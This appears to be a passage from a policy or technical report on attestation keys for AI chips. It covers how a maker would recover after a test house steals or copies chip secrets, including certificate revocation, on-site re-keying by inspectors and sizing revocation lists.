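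Researchers have published attacks that recover attestation keys from commercial processors. Makers have usually responded by issuing updates or, like Intel and Kigen, by arguing that the attack affected only outdated machines or test software. An update can prevent further extractions, but a thief who already has a key can keep using it. Verifiers also have to reject chips without the update; otherwise, the chips' owners can keep the vulnerable version.

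Tamper-responsive enclosures, which the US think tank IFP also proposes for AI chips, would help contain attacks on individual chips but would not help if someone copied a file of secrets at the factory.

Some ways of extracting a key destroy the chip or take it out of service for hours. Flashbots suggests sending each registered chip a random challenge every few minutes or hours and investigating missed replies. Network faults would cause some false alarms, and the method would not detect an attacker who extracts the key while the chip keeps running.

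### Recovering from a dishonest test house

The remedy depends on what the attacker took. Suppose first that the attacker steals the intermediate key that signed one batch of certificates. If the chips generated their own identity keys, those identity keys are still secret. The maker can compare the certificates with its production records, throw out any that match no chip, and have each remaining chip sign a nonce with its identity key. It then issues each of those chips a new certificate under a new signing key. The maker can do all this over the internet.

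If a dishonest test house had its own public key certified in place of a chip's, the chip's signature will not match its certificate. If the test house copied the chip's secrets, both it and the chip can produce the right signature, and no remote test can tell them apart.

| What happened | Can the old identity key support a new certificate? | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole the batch's certificate-signing key | Yes, if production records confirm the old certificate | Issue a new certificate remotely |
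| The test house certified an outside key | No | Connect to the chip directly and certify the public key it really has |
| The test house copied the chip's secrets | No | Connect to the chip directly and have it create a new secret |

A test house might copy the secrets of 12,000 chips before the maker finds out. The maker would have to stop the test house's equipment, save the logs, and then work out which chips are affected. This is quick if the registry records the factory, appliance, signing key and time for each certificate. If it records only the product name, the maker has to treat every chip of that model as suspect.

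The search might sort the 12,000 chips like this:

| Where the chips are | Number | What the maker does |
|---|---|---|
| In its own warehouses | 3,000 | Revokes the certificates and gives the chips new keys before sale |
| In data centres with internet access | 8,000 | Issues short licences and sends inspectors to give the chips new keys |
| At sites without internet access | 600 | Sends inspectors with new certificates and licences on a storage device |
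| Unknown | 400 | Revokes the certificates and refuses all renewals |

At 20 minutes per chip, ten inspectors working eight hours a day would need about 36 working days for the 8,600 chips in data centres and offline sites. Revoking all 12,000 certificates at once would cut off honest customers during that time. The maker could instead revoke each old certificate as soon as the chip has a new one, starting with the sites that matter most. The thief can still impersonate any chip whose old certificate hasn't been revoked, so the issuer should grant those chips only a week or so of running time and investigate any identity that makes two requests.

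The inspector has to connect to the chip through equipment that the owner doesn't control, or the owner could substitute a public key from another computer. On a Caliptra chip, the inspector could have the chip add new random values to its unused field-entropy fuses, and could then certify the resulting local identity key. Verifiers must then stop accepting the original identity key for that chip, because the thief still has a copy.

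A revocation list naming individual chips is practical at this scale. With 32-byte identifiers, 12,000 entries take up 384 kilobytes. Longer lists would also be manageable, because AI chips are rare. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. The maker should sign, number and date each list. A verifier without internet access can then receive the list on a storage device and reject it if it is, for example, more than 30 days old.

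Once a chip's certificate is revoked, other machines should reject its attestations, but revocation does not switch the chip off. The 400 missing chips will stop working only if they have metered licences that run out. Even then, they may keep working if the thief has copied symmetric licence keys, because the thief can use those keys to make new licences.

Some chips cannot receive a new identity key, because their secret is in locked fuses and they have no spare memory for another. The maker can replace these chips, or the regulator can stop relying on their attestations and have inspectors count them on site. A new security processor on the server board could attest to the server, but it would not prove which accelerator was attached unless the accelerator had a trustworthy key of its own. Designers can make the identity key replaceable by reserving fuses for at least one replacement secret,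 which would take another 64 bytes on a Caliptra chip.
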